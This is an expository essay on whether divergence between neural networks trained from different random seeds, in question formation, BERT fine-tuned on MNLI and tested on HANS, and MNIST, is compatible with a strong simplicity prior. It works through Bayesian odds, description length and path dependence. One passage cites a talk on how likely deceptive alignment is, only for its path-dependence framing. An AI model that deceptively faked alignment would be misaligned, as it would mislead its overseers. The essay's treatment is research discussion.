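# Whether Seed-to-Seed Divergence Is Compatible with a Strong Simplicity Prior

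## Random seeds, learned rules and simplicity priors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The two main sources of randomness are the weights' starting values and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines both. Two training runs that differ only in their seed usually produce networks that score similarly on familiar kinds of input, but these networks can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

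Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds sometimes learn different rules. This is awkward for one popular account of why neural networks generalise, which says that training has a built-in preference for simple functions and so finds the simple pattern behind the examples instead of memorising them. If that preference were sharp, every run should end with the simplest rule that fits the data. The divergence may mean that the preference is not sharp, or there may be a way to reconcile a sharp preference with the divergence. The answer depends largely on what "a preference for simplicity" means, since the phrase can refer to more than one thing.

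### What a seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks on the same task, using the seed to set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Both seem to matter, since they contributed about equally to the variation in results in a 2020 comparison by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite.

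The usual test of a trained network uses fresh inputs drawn in the same way as the training data, called in-distribution inputs. Inputs drawn in any other way are out-of-distribution. A good in-distribution score shows that the network gives the right answers on that kind of input, but it doesn't limit what the network does on other inputs, where a network with far more weights than examples can behave in many different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation.

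Underspecification is a different problem from misleading data. If doctors had drawn ink around the suspicious moles in a set of training photographs, a network could rely on the ink, and every run should show the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues looked for tests on which runs give different results, even though the runs differ only in arbitrary choices such as the seed. They found such tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Divergence is this kind of difference, where runs that differ only in seed end with different rules. Agreement means that the runs end with the same rule.

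Many networks are pretrained on a large, general body of data, then fine-tuned, which means trained for a shorter time on a specific task. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network can still diverge, as 100 copies of the language model BERT did.

### Question formation

A small task from linguistics shows divergence about as cleanly as anything does. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb (does, can, will) to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules produce this answer:

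- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, wherever it stands.

The hierarchical rule is correct for English, and applying it requires some knowledge of how the sentence is built. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", in the relative clause, while the main verb's auxiliary is "does". The linear rule therefore gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

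Linguists had long used this puzzle in an argument about children, who settle on the hierarchical rule even though, according to Noam Chomsky, they may never hear the sentences that would exclude the linear one. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, used it to test neural networks. They withheld from training every question built from a sentence like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing, where a clause separates the subject from its verb. This left an ambiguous training set, meaning data that two or more rules fit equally well. The networks did see such sentences in a separate copying task, where the output repeats the input, so only turning them into questions was new.

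The withheld questions are the out-of-distribution test. Scoring uses only the first word of the output, since "does" or "doesn't" identifies the rule. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, although both score 100% in-distribution.

McCoy and colleagues trained six recurrent architectures on each of two small fragments of English, using 100 random initialisations each time, for a total of 1,200 networks. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Accuracy on the withheld questions often varied considerably between networks with the same architecture. In one architecture, most networks scored low but one was nearly perfect.

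Later work uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Zhao and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer from 80 seeds on a version of the task. Scores on the out-of-distribution questions were bimodal, with most runs at 100% and some at 0%. Three-layer transformers trained on the same data clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. The clean split therefore seems to require a large enough network.

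It also requires the run to stabilise. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, the source of the unicorn sentences. Every run reached perfect in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging during training in some runs, while the runs that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100%. "Each run ends with one rule or the other" is therefore an idealisation that fits only the stable runs well.

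### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian probability supplies the vocabulary for asking which of two fitting rules a run should end with. Write S for the training set and f for a function that the network might compute. The prior P(f) is the probability of f before anyone takes the data into account. The likelihood P(S | f) is the probability of the data if f is the true function. The posterior P(f | S) is the probability of f once the data are in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

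P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

If the examples contain no noise, the likelihood becomes very simple. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, set it to 1 if f gets every training example right and to 0 otherwise. P(S) is then the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Now compare the hierarchical rule H with the linear rule L on the ambiguous training set. Both have a likelihood of 1, and P(S) is the same for both, so:

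P(H | S) / P(L | S) = P(H) / P(L)

Because H and L both fit the training data perfectly, the odds between them depend only on the prior. Another million ambiguous sentences would eliminate many other functions, such as those that memorise the earlier sentences and guess at the rest, but would not change these odds.

Mingard and colleagues define a neural network's prior as the probability that the network computes each function when its weights are drawn at random, as they are at the start of training. Repeating the draw many times and keeping only the networks that fit all the data gives the posterior. Nobody trains networks this way, because it would take far too long for any real task. Instead, an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradually adjusts the weights to improve the fit. So the paper also defines the probability that an optimiser, started from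 random weights, ends at a given function f. This probability measures the size of f's basin, the region of weight space from which training leads to f. It need not equal the posterior probability of f, and how close the two are has to be measured.

Language models predict every word of a sentence, not just the auxiliary, so two grammars can both allow all the training sentences and still assign them different probabilities. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compares two such grammars on a simpler task, in which a verb agrees either with its subject (hierarchical) or with the nearest noun (linear). On the paper's more varied dataset, the linear grammar fit slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −616 against −639. But it needed 63 production rules where the hierarchical grammar needed 38, and its log-prior was much lower, −619 against −367.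 The hierarchical grammar therefore had the higher total, −1006 against −1235, so the prior decided the comparison here too, even though the two grammars did not fit equally well.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

A prior that favours simple functions needs a measure of simplicity, and the standard one is description length, K, the number of bits needed to specify a function in a stated language. A string of a thousand alternating zeros and ones has a short description ("repeat 01 five hundred times"), whereas the record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, K is called Kolmogorov complexity and is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use stand-ins based on file compression.

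Description length depends on the language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the difference for any particular object can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen.

A simplicity prior gives a function less probability the longer its description. The usual form is

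P(f) ∝ 2^(−βK(f))

where β sets how steeply probability falls with length. For β = 1 there is a neat way to see where the formula comes from. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K). For two rules that fit the data equally well, the odds are 2 to the power of β times the difference in their lengths. With β = 1, a rule that is one bit shorter is twice as probable, and a rule that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable.

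A simplicity prior is *strong* if it makes simple functions enormously more probable than typical functions in the whole space. Typical functions are complex, because the number of functions grows exponentially with K. A prior needs a heavy bias towards simplicity just to offset that growth, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bias of neural networks does offset it. A prior is *sharp* if it makes the simplest rule that fits the data much more probable than the next simplest one that fits. A strong prior may not be sharp, because both of those rules can be simple. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that only two rules, A and B, fit the training data.

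| Prior | Rule A (simplest that fits) | Rule B (next simplest) | A typical function | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and sharp | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^33 | 99.9% |
| Strong, not sharp | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10^33 | 67% |
| Neither | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 | 50% |

Both strong priors favour rule A over a typical function by a factor of 10^30. They differ only in their treatment of rule B: one favours A over B a thousandfold, the other twofold. With β = 1, these advantages correspond to gaps of about ten bits and one bit between A and B. The same formula with the same β can therefore be sharp for one training set and not for another, depending on which rules fit. If a prior of this form is sharp, it is also strong, because a typical function is longer than rule B, so the prior favours A over a typical function by even more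 than it favours A over B.

### Minimisers and samplers

Learners can use the same prior differently. A *minimiser* always returns the simplest rule that fits, so the seed makes no difference unless two rules tie exactly. A *sampler* draws a rule at random from the posterior. Under the prior that is strong but not sharp, the minimiser returns rule A in every run, while the sampler returns rule B in one run out of three. A one-bit gap between the rules is enough to make all the minimiser's runs agree, but the sampler (with β = 1) needs a gap of about ten bits before nearly all its runs agree.

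Ahuja and colleagues modelled the ideal learner more or less in the first way. They picked the grammar with the highest posterior and checked whether transformers generalised accordingly. Choosing between this approach and sampling hardly matters when the log-posteriors are −1006 and −1235, because a sampler confined to those two grammars would practically never return the linear one, but it matters a great deal when the posteriors are nearly tied.

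The two learners are the ends of one scale. As β grows, a sampler with the prior 2^(−βK) behaves more like a minimiser. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a similar relation for weights instead of rules. If a process moves the weights towards lower loss but also changes them at random, in the long run it visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to e^(−C/T), where C is the loss and T is a temperature that sets the size of the random changes. When T is close to zero, the process spends nearly all its time at the lowest loss. At higher temperatures, the width of a valley of the loss matters as well as its depth, so the process can be more likely to be in a broad valley than in a slightly deeper but narrow one.

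With the seed fixed, a training run is a deterministic procedure that reduces the loss from its starting point. A distribution over rules appears only across many seeds, so actual training is not exactly a minimiser or a sampler. How much anyone can infer about the prior from a few divergent runs depends on whether that distribution is closer to a minimiser's or a sampler's.

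## Why a sharp simplicity prior predicts agreement between runs

If training works like a sampler and its prior penalises every extra bit of description, we can calculate what share of runs should end with each rule. The argument against a sharp prior rests on this calculation, and we can also use it to work out how much an experiment with 10 or 100 seeds can establish.

### The argument step by step

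The view that training sharply prefers simple rules still has defenders. The essay *deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) describes learning as an attempt to reconstruct the program behind a set of observations. Since infinitely many programs could have produced the same observations, the essay appeals to Occam's razor in the form Ray Solomonoff gave it in the 1960s, which measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program. Anyone who thinks training sharply prefers rules that are simple in this sense has to answer the following argument.

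1. Each run draws its final rule at random from the posterior, independently of the other runs.
2. The rival rules fit the training data equally well, so only the prior separates them.
3. The prior is that of the untrained network, and it divides a rule's probability by 2^β for every extra bit of description.
4. The odds in favour of the simpler rule are therefore 2^(βΔK) to 1, where ΔK is the difference in description length between the two rules.
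5. If the prior is sharp for this training set, βΔK is large, and nearly all runs end with the simpler rule.
6. Runs that differ only in seed often end with different rules.
7. So the prior is not sharp for this training set, or one of the assumptions about sampling, equal fit and the penalty per bit is false.

The sampling assumption has some experimental support. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of the same small network and found that SGD reached each function about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. But they distinguished functions by their outputs on held-out examples from the same datasets. Rival rules mostly agree on such examples, so the match may not hold for inputs where the rules disagree.

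A sharp simplicity prior is no easier to defend if we treat training as a minimiser, which always picks the simplest rule, instead of a sampler. A sampler can occasionally produce a run that disagrees with the others. With a minimiser, a single such run would refute the account unless the two rules were exactly equally simple.

Equal fit is a demanding condition when a network outputs probabilities, because the likelihood multiplies over all the training examples and tiny differences accumulate. If one rule improves the network's predictions by a ten-thousandth of a bit per example, it saves ten bits over 100,000 examples, which favors that rule by 1,024 to 1 before the prior is taken into account. Two rules can differ this much and still have the same accuracy to several decimal places. The question-formation task largely avoids this problem if one counts only right and wrong answers, since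 both rules get every training question right.

A "rule" in these experiments is usually a family of functions that give the same answers on the test and differ elsewhere, so the odds between two rules depend on the total probability of each family, not just on the penalty per bit. If rule B came in 1,000 variants, each ten bits longer than the single version of rule A, the variants together would have about the same probability as rule A, and the runs would split nearly evenly. ΔK is then best read as an effective gap that accounts for the number of variants as well as the length of the shortest one.

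### From bits to frequencies

Write g for the product βΔK, the effective gap in bits. The probability that a run ends with the simpler rule is

p = 2^g / (2^g + 1)

and the probability that n independent runs all end with the same rule is

p^n + (1 − p)^n

The second term covers the case where every run ends with the longer rule, and it adds little once the gap exceeds about one bit. With β = 1, a sampler choosing between two rules behaves as follows over 100 runs.

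| Gap in bits | Odds for the simpler rule | Expected runs with the longer rule | Chance that all 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 | practically zero |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33 | practically zero |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20 | practically zero |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

A difference of only about ten bits in K separates an even split from near-unanimity. One character of plain text usually takes eight bits, so if K were the length of an ordinary program file, a single extra character would put a rule at a disadvantage of 256 to 1. Two rules that a person would describe quite differently could easily be dozens of bits apart. For the runs to split, the two rules would need to have almost exactly the same K. Divergence therefore looks like a problem for the simplicity account, because it seems to require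 either a coincidence or some reason why such close ties should be common.

A sharp prior still allows occasional disagreement between runs. At a gap of ten bits, an experiment with 100 runs has a 9% chance of producing at least one run that ends with the other rule, and an experiment with 10,000 runs should produce about ten. Whether such runs count against a sharp prior therefore depends on how many there are.

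### From frequencies back to bits

Running the calculation in reverse turns a split between runs into a gap. If a share s of the runs ends with the simpler rule, then

g = log₂( s / (1 − s) )

An 80/20 split gives odds of 4 to 1, so βΔK is 2 bits. For a 99/1 split, βΔK is 6.6 bits. The split determines only this product, so an 80/20 split could mean that the rules differ by 2 bits with β = 1 or by 20 bits with β = 0.1. Running more seeds on the same training set cannot distinguish these cases. That requires an independent estimate of β or a series of training sets for which ΔK changes by a known amount.

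Small samples also make the estimate less precise. If 80 runs out of 100 end with one rule, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.3 to 2.8 bits. If only 10 runs are done and 8 end with that rule, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 5.3 bits, so we can't tell which rule the training favours.

Even complete agreement between runs is weak evidence for a sharp prior. Suppose all 50 of 50 runs end with the same rule. If the other rule had a 5.8% chance of appearing in each run, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 50 runs produced it. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that the odds are at least 16 to 1, a gap of about 4 bits. More generally, n runs that all agree establish a gap of about log₂(n/3) bits, so each further bit requires twice as many runs. Establishing a gap of ten bits would take about 3,070 runs, all ending with the same rule.

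Confirming a prior sharp enough to give a ten-bit gap takes thousands of runs, but ten can be enough to make such a gap very hard to believe. If the gap is ten bits and the assumptions about sampling and equal fit hold, the chance of two or more dissenters among ten runs is about 4 in 100,000.

Runs can also agree because of the data, and that kind of agreement is not evidence of how the prior ranks the rules. In the Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, independently trained networks behaved more alike on out-of-distribution inputs when the task was harder, apparently because a hard task has fewer successful solutions. The networks' weights, however, became less alike. Runs may therefore agree on a rule because no other rule fit the training data, so a fair test of the prior needs a training set known to be ambiguous.

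### A hundred copies of BERT

The question-formation data were artificial and deliberately ambiguous, but the experiment that made divergence between seeds widely known used ordinary English. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier, the small layer on top of BERT that turns its output into one of the three labels.

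The copies behaved almost identically on new MNLI pairs. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Out of 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and two colleagues designed to detect networks that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. This often gives the right answer, but it fails when the words change places. For example, a network that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

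HANS has thirty subcategories, in half of which the shortcuts give the right answer. On pairs where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer, the 100 copies differed enormously in most subcategories:

| Type of pair | Example of a sentence and a false inference from it | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist"; "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
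| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"; "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw"; "The banker called the tourists" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists"; "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers"; "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

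McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss surface, which gives the training loss for every possible setting of the weights. They suggest that this surface probably has many local minima, which are settings from which no small change lowers the loss. Nothing in a "low-bias learner" such as a neural network favours one of these minima over another, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one it reaches. They proposed using models with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others, or training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer minima fail to account for them.

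"BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together" also contrasts BERT with people. Children hear different sentences but, as Chomsky argued, end up with much the same grammar, whereas the copies of BERT saw identical examples and generalised differently. This supports the idea that people have a stronger bias than BERT, but it isn't decisive. Years of conversation might rule out more of the wrong grammars than MNLI does, which would produce agreement without a stronger bias.

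"Low-bias" fits some of the results better than others. On passives, all 100 copies made the same mistake almost every time. In more than twenty of the thirty subcategories, the standard deviation between copies was about five percentage points or less, and in several of those the shared answer was wrong. If training favored none of the rules that fit MNLI over the others, the copies should have disagreed about passives as well. Training seems to favor one rule strongly for some kinds of sentence and only slightly, if at all, for others. A prior of the form 2^(−βK) can produce this pattern because the gap between the best rule and its nearest rival varies between questions.

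Two features of the experiment limit its use in the numbered argument. First, most of the scores are intermediate. A copy that gets 41% of the prepositional-phrase pairs right is not consistently following the shortcut or the correct grammar, so there is no clean split to convert into bits. Second, every copy gets about 16% of the MNLI pairs wrong, so we can't assume that the competing rules fit the data exactly equally well, as they do in question formation. The BERT result shows that seeds can change how a network generalises from realistic data, but the artificial task is better for estimating a gap in bits.

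### Path dependence as a rival explanation

The sampler and the minimiser both assign each finished rule a score, such as its description length, and the scores determine how often runs end with that rule. Another possibility is that no such score exists, because the rule a run ends with depends on what it happened to learn first.

Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of events during training. For example, a network might be able to handle a group of examples with either of two features. Once it has learned one, the error on those examples is small, so there is little pressure to learn the other. If the feature it learns first depends on chance, so does the rule it builds on that feature. Under strong path dependence, we could not predict how often runs will end with each of two rules from the rules' length or number of parts, and would have to follow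 training stage by stage.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, contrasts this picture of high path dependence with low path dependence, in which all training paths lead to essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger cites the BERT experiment as evidence for high path dependence. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites the work of Mingard and colleagues, along with grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible, along with a range of cases in between.

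The BERT result is weaker evidence for path dependence than this use of it suggests. A sampler whose odds depended only on description length would also pick the longer of two rules in a third of its runs if that rule were one bit longer. Random outcomes are path dependent when no measure of the finished rules, computed without following the training, predicts how often each rule appears.

Such a measure may not be enough. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a set of notes from 2024, describes a loss surface with two craters. Their deepest points look identical from close up, but one crater has a long valley leading down into it and the other stands alone. Gradient descent can only go downhill, so it will reach the crater with the valley from far more starting points. In a network, the valley corresponds to a structure that training can build one useful piece at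 a time, and the isolated crater to a structure whose pieces are useful only once they are all in place. Two rules with equally long descriptions could therefore be learned in very different shares of the runs. The notes include a conjecture that, in a precise version of this argument, the share falls exponentially with the number of pieces that have to appear together.

The same notes offer an explanation of why runs can score alike and still differ. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 1,000 small structures a network could learn, and each run has an 80% chance of learning each one. Nearly every run will learn between 775 and 825 of them, so the overall scores will be very close. Yet any particular structure, including one that decides how the network handles swapped subjects and objects, will be missing from a fifth of the runs. This fits the narrow range of MNLI scores, but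 it doesn't fully explain the results. If each run's mistakes had fallen on the MNLI pairs at random, two runs with 84% accuracy would have agreed on at most 73% of the pairs, but they agreed on 93.1%. Much of what the runs learned was the same, and chance seems to have affected only the rest.

Several recent experiments test parts of the path-dependence account directly:

- **Small changes early in training.** Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks with all other randomness removed and altered one network in each pair. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the two networks to separate low-loss regions of weight space, whereas later the same change did not. Separate regions need not mean different rules.
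- **Initial weights combined with data order.** Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about the positions of cities. After fine-tuning on a new geometry task, their out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then took ten of the runs and paired the initial weights of some with the data order of others. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights.
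- **The size of the initial weights.** Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of different sizes. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, mean test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference.

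The result of the last of these experiments depends heavily on the training recipe. When Das and colleagues switched to a well-tuned version of SGD, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, accuracy no longer differed between starting sizes and rose to 94.2%. They conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from such penalties, explicit or implicit, acting throughout training, and not from the untrained network. If they are right, the third step of the argument uses the wrong prior. However, they measured in-distribution accuracy averaged over ten seeds for each starting size. That average could be the same for every starting size even if individual seeds learned rules that differ on unfamiliar inputs.

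Researchers disagree partly about what "path dependence" means. In a toy demonstration, someone trains a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, with a penalty on its weights for about the first 100 steps, then without it. The resulting boundary between the two classes differs from that of a network that never had the penalty, and the difference persists for at least 5,000 steps. Some researchers count this as path dependence even if practically every random seed would give the ordinary boundary, because a simple intervention is enough to produce a result that random seeds might produce once in 10^15 runs. Others agree that the intervention works but say that the path doesn't matter if ordinary seeds all give the same result.

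The second usage is the relevant one for divergence between seeds. An outcome that random seeds reach once in 10^15 runs corresponds to a gap of about 50 bits, so the seeds would agree for all practical purposes, even if a deliberate intervention could produce that outcome. Seeds can also disagree about one rule while agreeing about most others. How path-dependent neural network training is may vary with the recipe and the behaviour.

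### Where four replies break the argument

Someone who wants to keep a simplicity prior can accept that the runs diverge but question another step in the argument. There are four such replies, each to a different step.

| Reply | The step it questions | How runs can diverge on this reply |
|---|---|---|
| The rival rules are nearly tied in simplicity | None of the assumptions, only the inference from "not sharp for this training set" to a weak preference in general | ΔK is so small that even a steep penalty per bit gives modest odds |
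| Small training noise decides close cases | Runs sample from the posterior | Each run mostly follows the simplicity ranking, but random disturbances can reverse the order of two rules that are close |
| The pretrained network is the real prior | The prior is that of the untrained network | Pretraining has already made some rules easier to reach, and this need not favour the shortest one |
| Simplicity is measured in the wrong terms | K, as people calculate it, is the quantity that training penalises | The rule that looks much simpler on paper may have no such advantage inside a network |

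Path dependence also conflicts with the sampling assumption, but it could limit a measure of simplicity more than noise does. If noise only decides close cases, the measure still predicts which solution training finds when one is much simpler than the others. It may fail even then if training is strongly path-dependent.

Appealing to near-ties means accepting the argument's conclusion that the prior is not sharp for the training set in question, though it may still be strong. This reply needs a reason to expect ties within a few bits to be common. One possible reason comes from *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which treats learning as an attempt to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of the data given the rule. A longer rule that predicts the data better becomes worth its extra length as the examples accumulate, so the preferred feature can change with the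 size of the training set. Near the size at which the preference changes, the rules based on the two features must give almost the same total length.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has examined simplicity arguments about AI systems, finds the discussion often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger gives a more definite measure, which is the length of the algorithm that the weights implement when it is rewritten as code. But the choice of programming language can easily change the difference in length between two rules by more than ten bits, which is the gap between predicting an even split and predicting near-unanimity. Even if the hierarchical rule is twenty bits shorter than the linear one, that difference doesn't reliably predict how 100 runs will divide between them unless the language matches what is easy for a network to represent.

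## How strong the measured bias towards simple functions is

The expected split of 100 runs between two rules depends on β, the penalty per bit, as much as on the rules themselves. Researchers can measure something close to β by drawing weights at random in networks small enough that the same function turns up repeatedly. The results suggest that the prior favours simple functions over typical ones by many orders of magnitude, but only by about a factor of two for each bit.

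### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs can form 2^7 = 128 patterns, so a list of 128 outputs, one for each pattern, completely describes what the network computes. There are 2^128 possible lists, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

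They drew random weights 100 million times, recorded the list that each network produced and counted how often each list came up. They compared each list's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to the compression in ZIP files. This complexity is low for a list built from repeated pieces and high for a list with no visible pattern.

Some lists came up many orders of magnitude more often than they would have if all functions had been equally likely, in which case no list would have come up twice. Frequency fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, and this pattern held for several other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. The network could also compute functions that weren't simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on 1,000 functions picked at random from all 2^128, it learned every one perfectly.

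A result from algorithmic information theory, the coding theorem, had led them to expect this. Their version of it puts a ceiling on the probability of each function:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K is the Lempel-Ziv estimate, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. For the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so the ceiling halves with every 2.6 additional units of complexity. The constant a corresponds to β, but a Lempel-Ziv unit is not exactly a bit of program length, so 0.38 is not an estimate of β for Kolmogorov complexity.

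The formula gives only an upper bound on probability, so complex functions must be improbable, but simple functions can be improbable too. For example, a very short program can copy a string of bits, yet a fully connected network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone will tend to fail on even ones, because the last digit of every example was 1. The upper bound also holds for a network with no bias at all. If every function had probability 2^(−128), none would exceed 2^(−K), since K is at most about 128. Valle Pérez and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics is not fully rigorous for short strings and computable approximations of K.

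For divergence between seeds, the main limitation is that upper bounds on the probabilities of two rules do not determine the ratio of those probabilities. Two rules with the same K have the same upper bound, but one rule's probability could be just below it and the other's could be a thousand times lower. Functions that random sampling produces tend to have probabilities near the bound, so 2^(−aK + b) is a fair estimate for them. It may be a poor estimate for a rule that looks simple but rarely appears in the samples.

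### Why simple functions fill more of weight space

The usual explanation for this bias is redundancy. If a function needs only a few of the network's weights, the rest can vary freely, so a great many settings of the weights compute it. Very few settings compute a function that needs every weight to have a precise value.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this idea into a theorem about what they call the "dumbest possible" learner, which picks weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Suppose that the large network has width W and depth D, and that a small network of width w and depth d could have produced the labels. The random learner's error on new examples is then at most about

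w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about ten million weights. If a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep explains the data, the product in the formula is only 300,000.

The proof starts from the small network and counts the ways to build it into the large one. The weight settings that do this fill an exponentially larger volume than the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. Earlier proofs allowed each weight only a fixed set of values, because exact copies of the small network have zero volume when weights can vary continuously. Madhow and Wang show that each weight can move within a small range without changing the function much, which gives the copies a positive volume. They also prove a version in which an adversary has corrupted some labels.

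This is good theoretical support for a strong prior, but it doesn't bear on sharpness. The theorem bounds only the in-distribution error, which is zero for both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so both rules satisfy the bound regardless of how the volume is divided between them.

### A million runs on handwritten digits

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues measured how often training reaches each function on a more realistic task, classifying MNIST's images of handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it got all of them right, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They did this a million times from different random starting weights.

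Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images. By this definition, 2^100, or about 10^30, functions fit the training data.

For comparison, Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior. They used a Gaussian process instead of drawing random weights and discarding the networks that did not fit. The outputs of an extremely wide network with random weights follow a multivariate normal distribution, and one can calculate that distribution, condition it on the training labels and draw test answers from it directly.

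Of the 10^30 possible functions, a few tens had 90% of the probability, and they were the same functions for SGD and random sampling. The two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, although the average probability of a function that fits the training data is 10^(−30). The methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. About one function in 10^25 makes three or fewer mistakes on the test images, so the bias towards accurate functions is very strong.

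Even if 30 functions out of 10^30 hold 90% of the probability, two runs may find the same function only about 3% of the time. The chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the functions. If the 30 functions share the 90% equally, each has a probability of 3%, and their squares add up to 30 × 0.03² = 2.7%. An unequal division would give a higher figure, so 2.7% is the minimum.

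However, these runs average only 1.88 mistakes each, so two runs disagree on fewer than four of the 100 images on average. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. An image's probability of being misread varied by orders of magnitude between images, and multiplying these probabilities predicted how often each complete set of answers appeared. A few hard images can therefore produce many functions. For example, five images that each have a 50% chance of being misread would give 2^5 = 32 equally common functions.

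Runs that had learned rival rules would make correlated mistakes. For example, a network that follows the linear rule in question formation gets nearly all the withheld questions wrong. The digit experiment therefore shows that a strong prior can coexist with divergence between functions, but that divergence consists of separate small differences, so it is weaker evidence about runs that split between two general rules.

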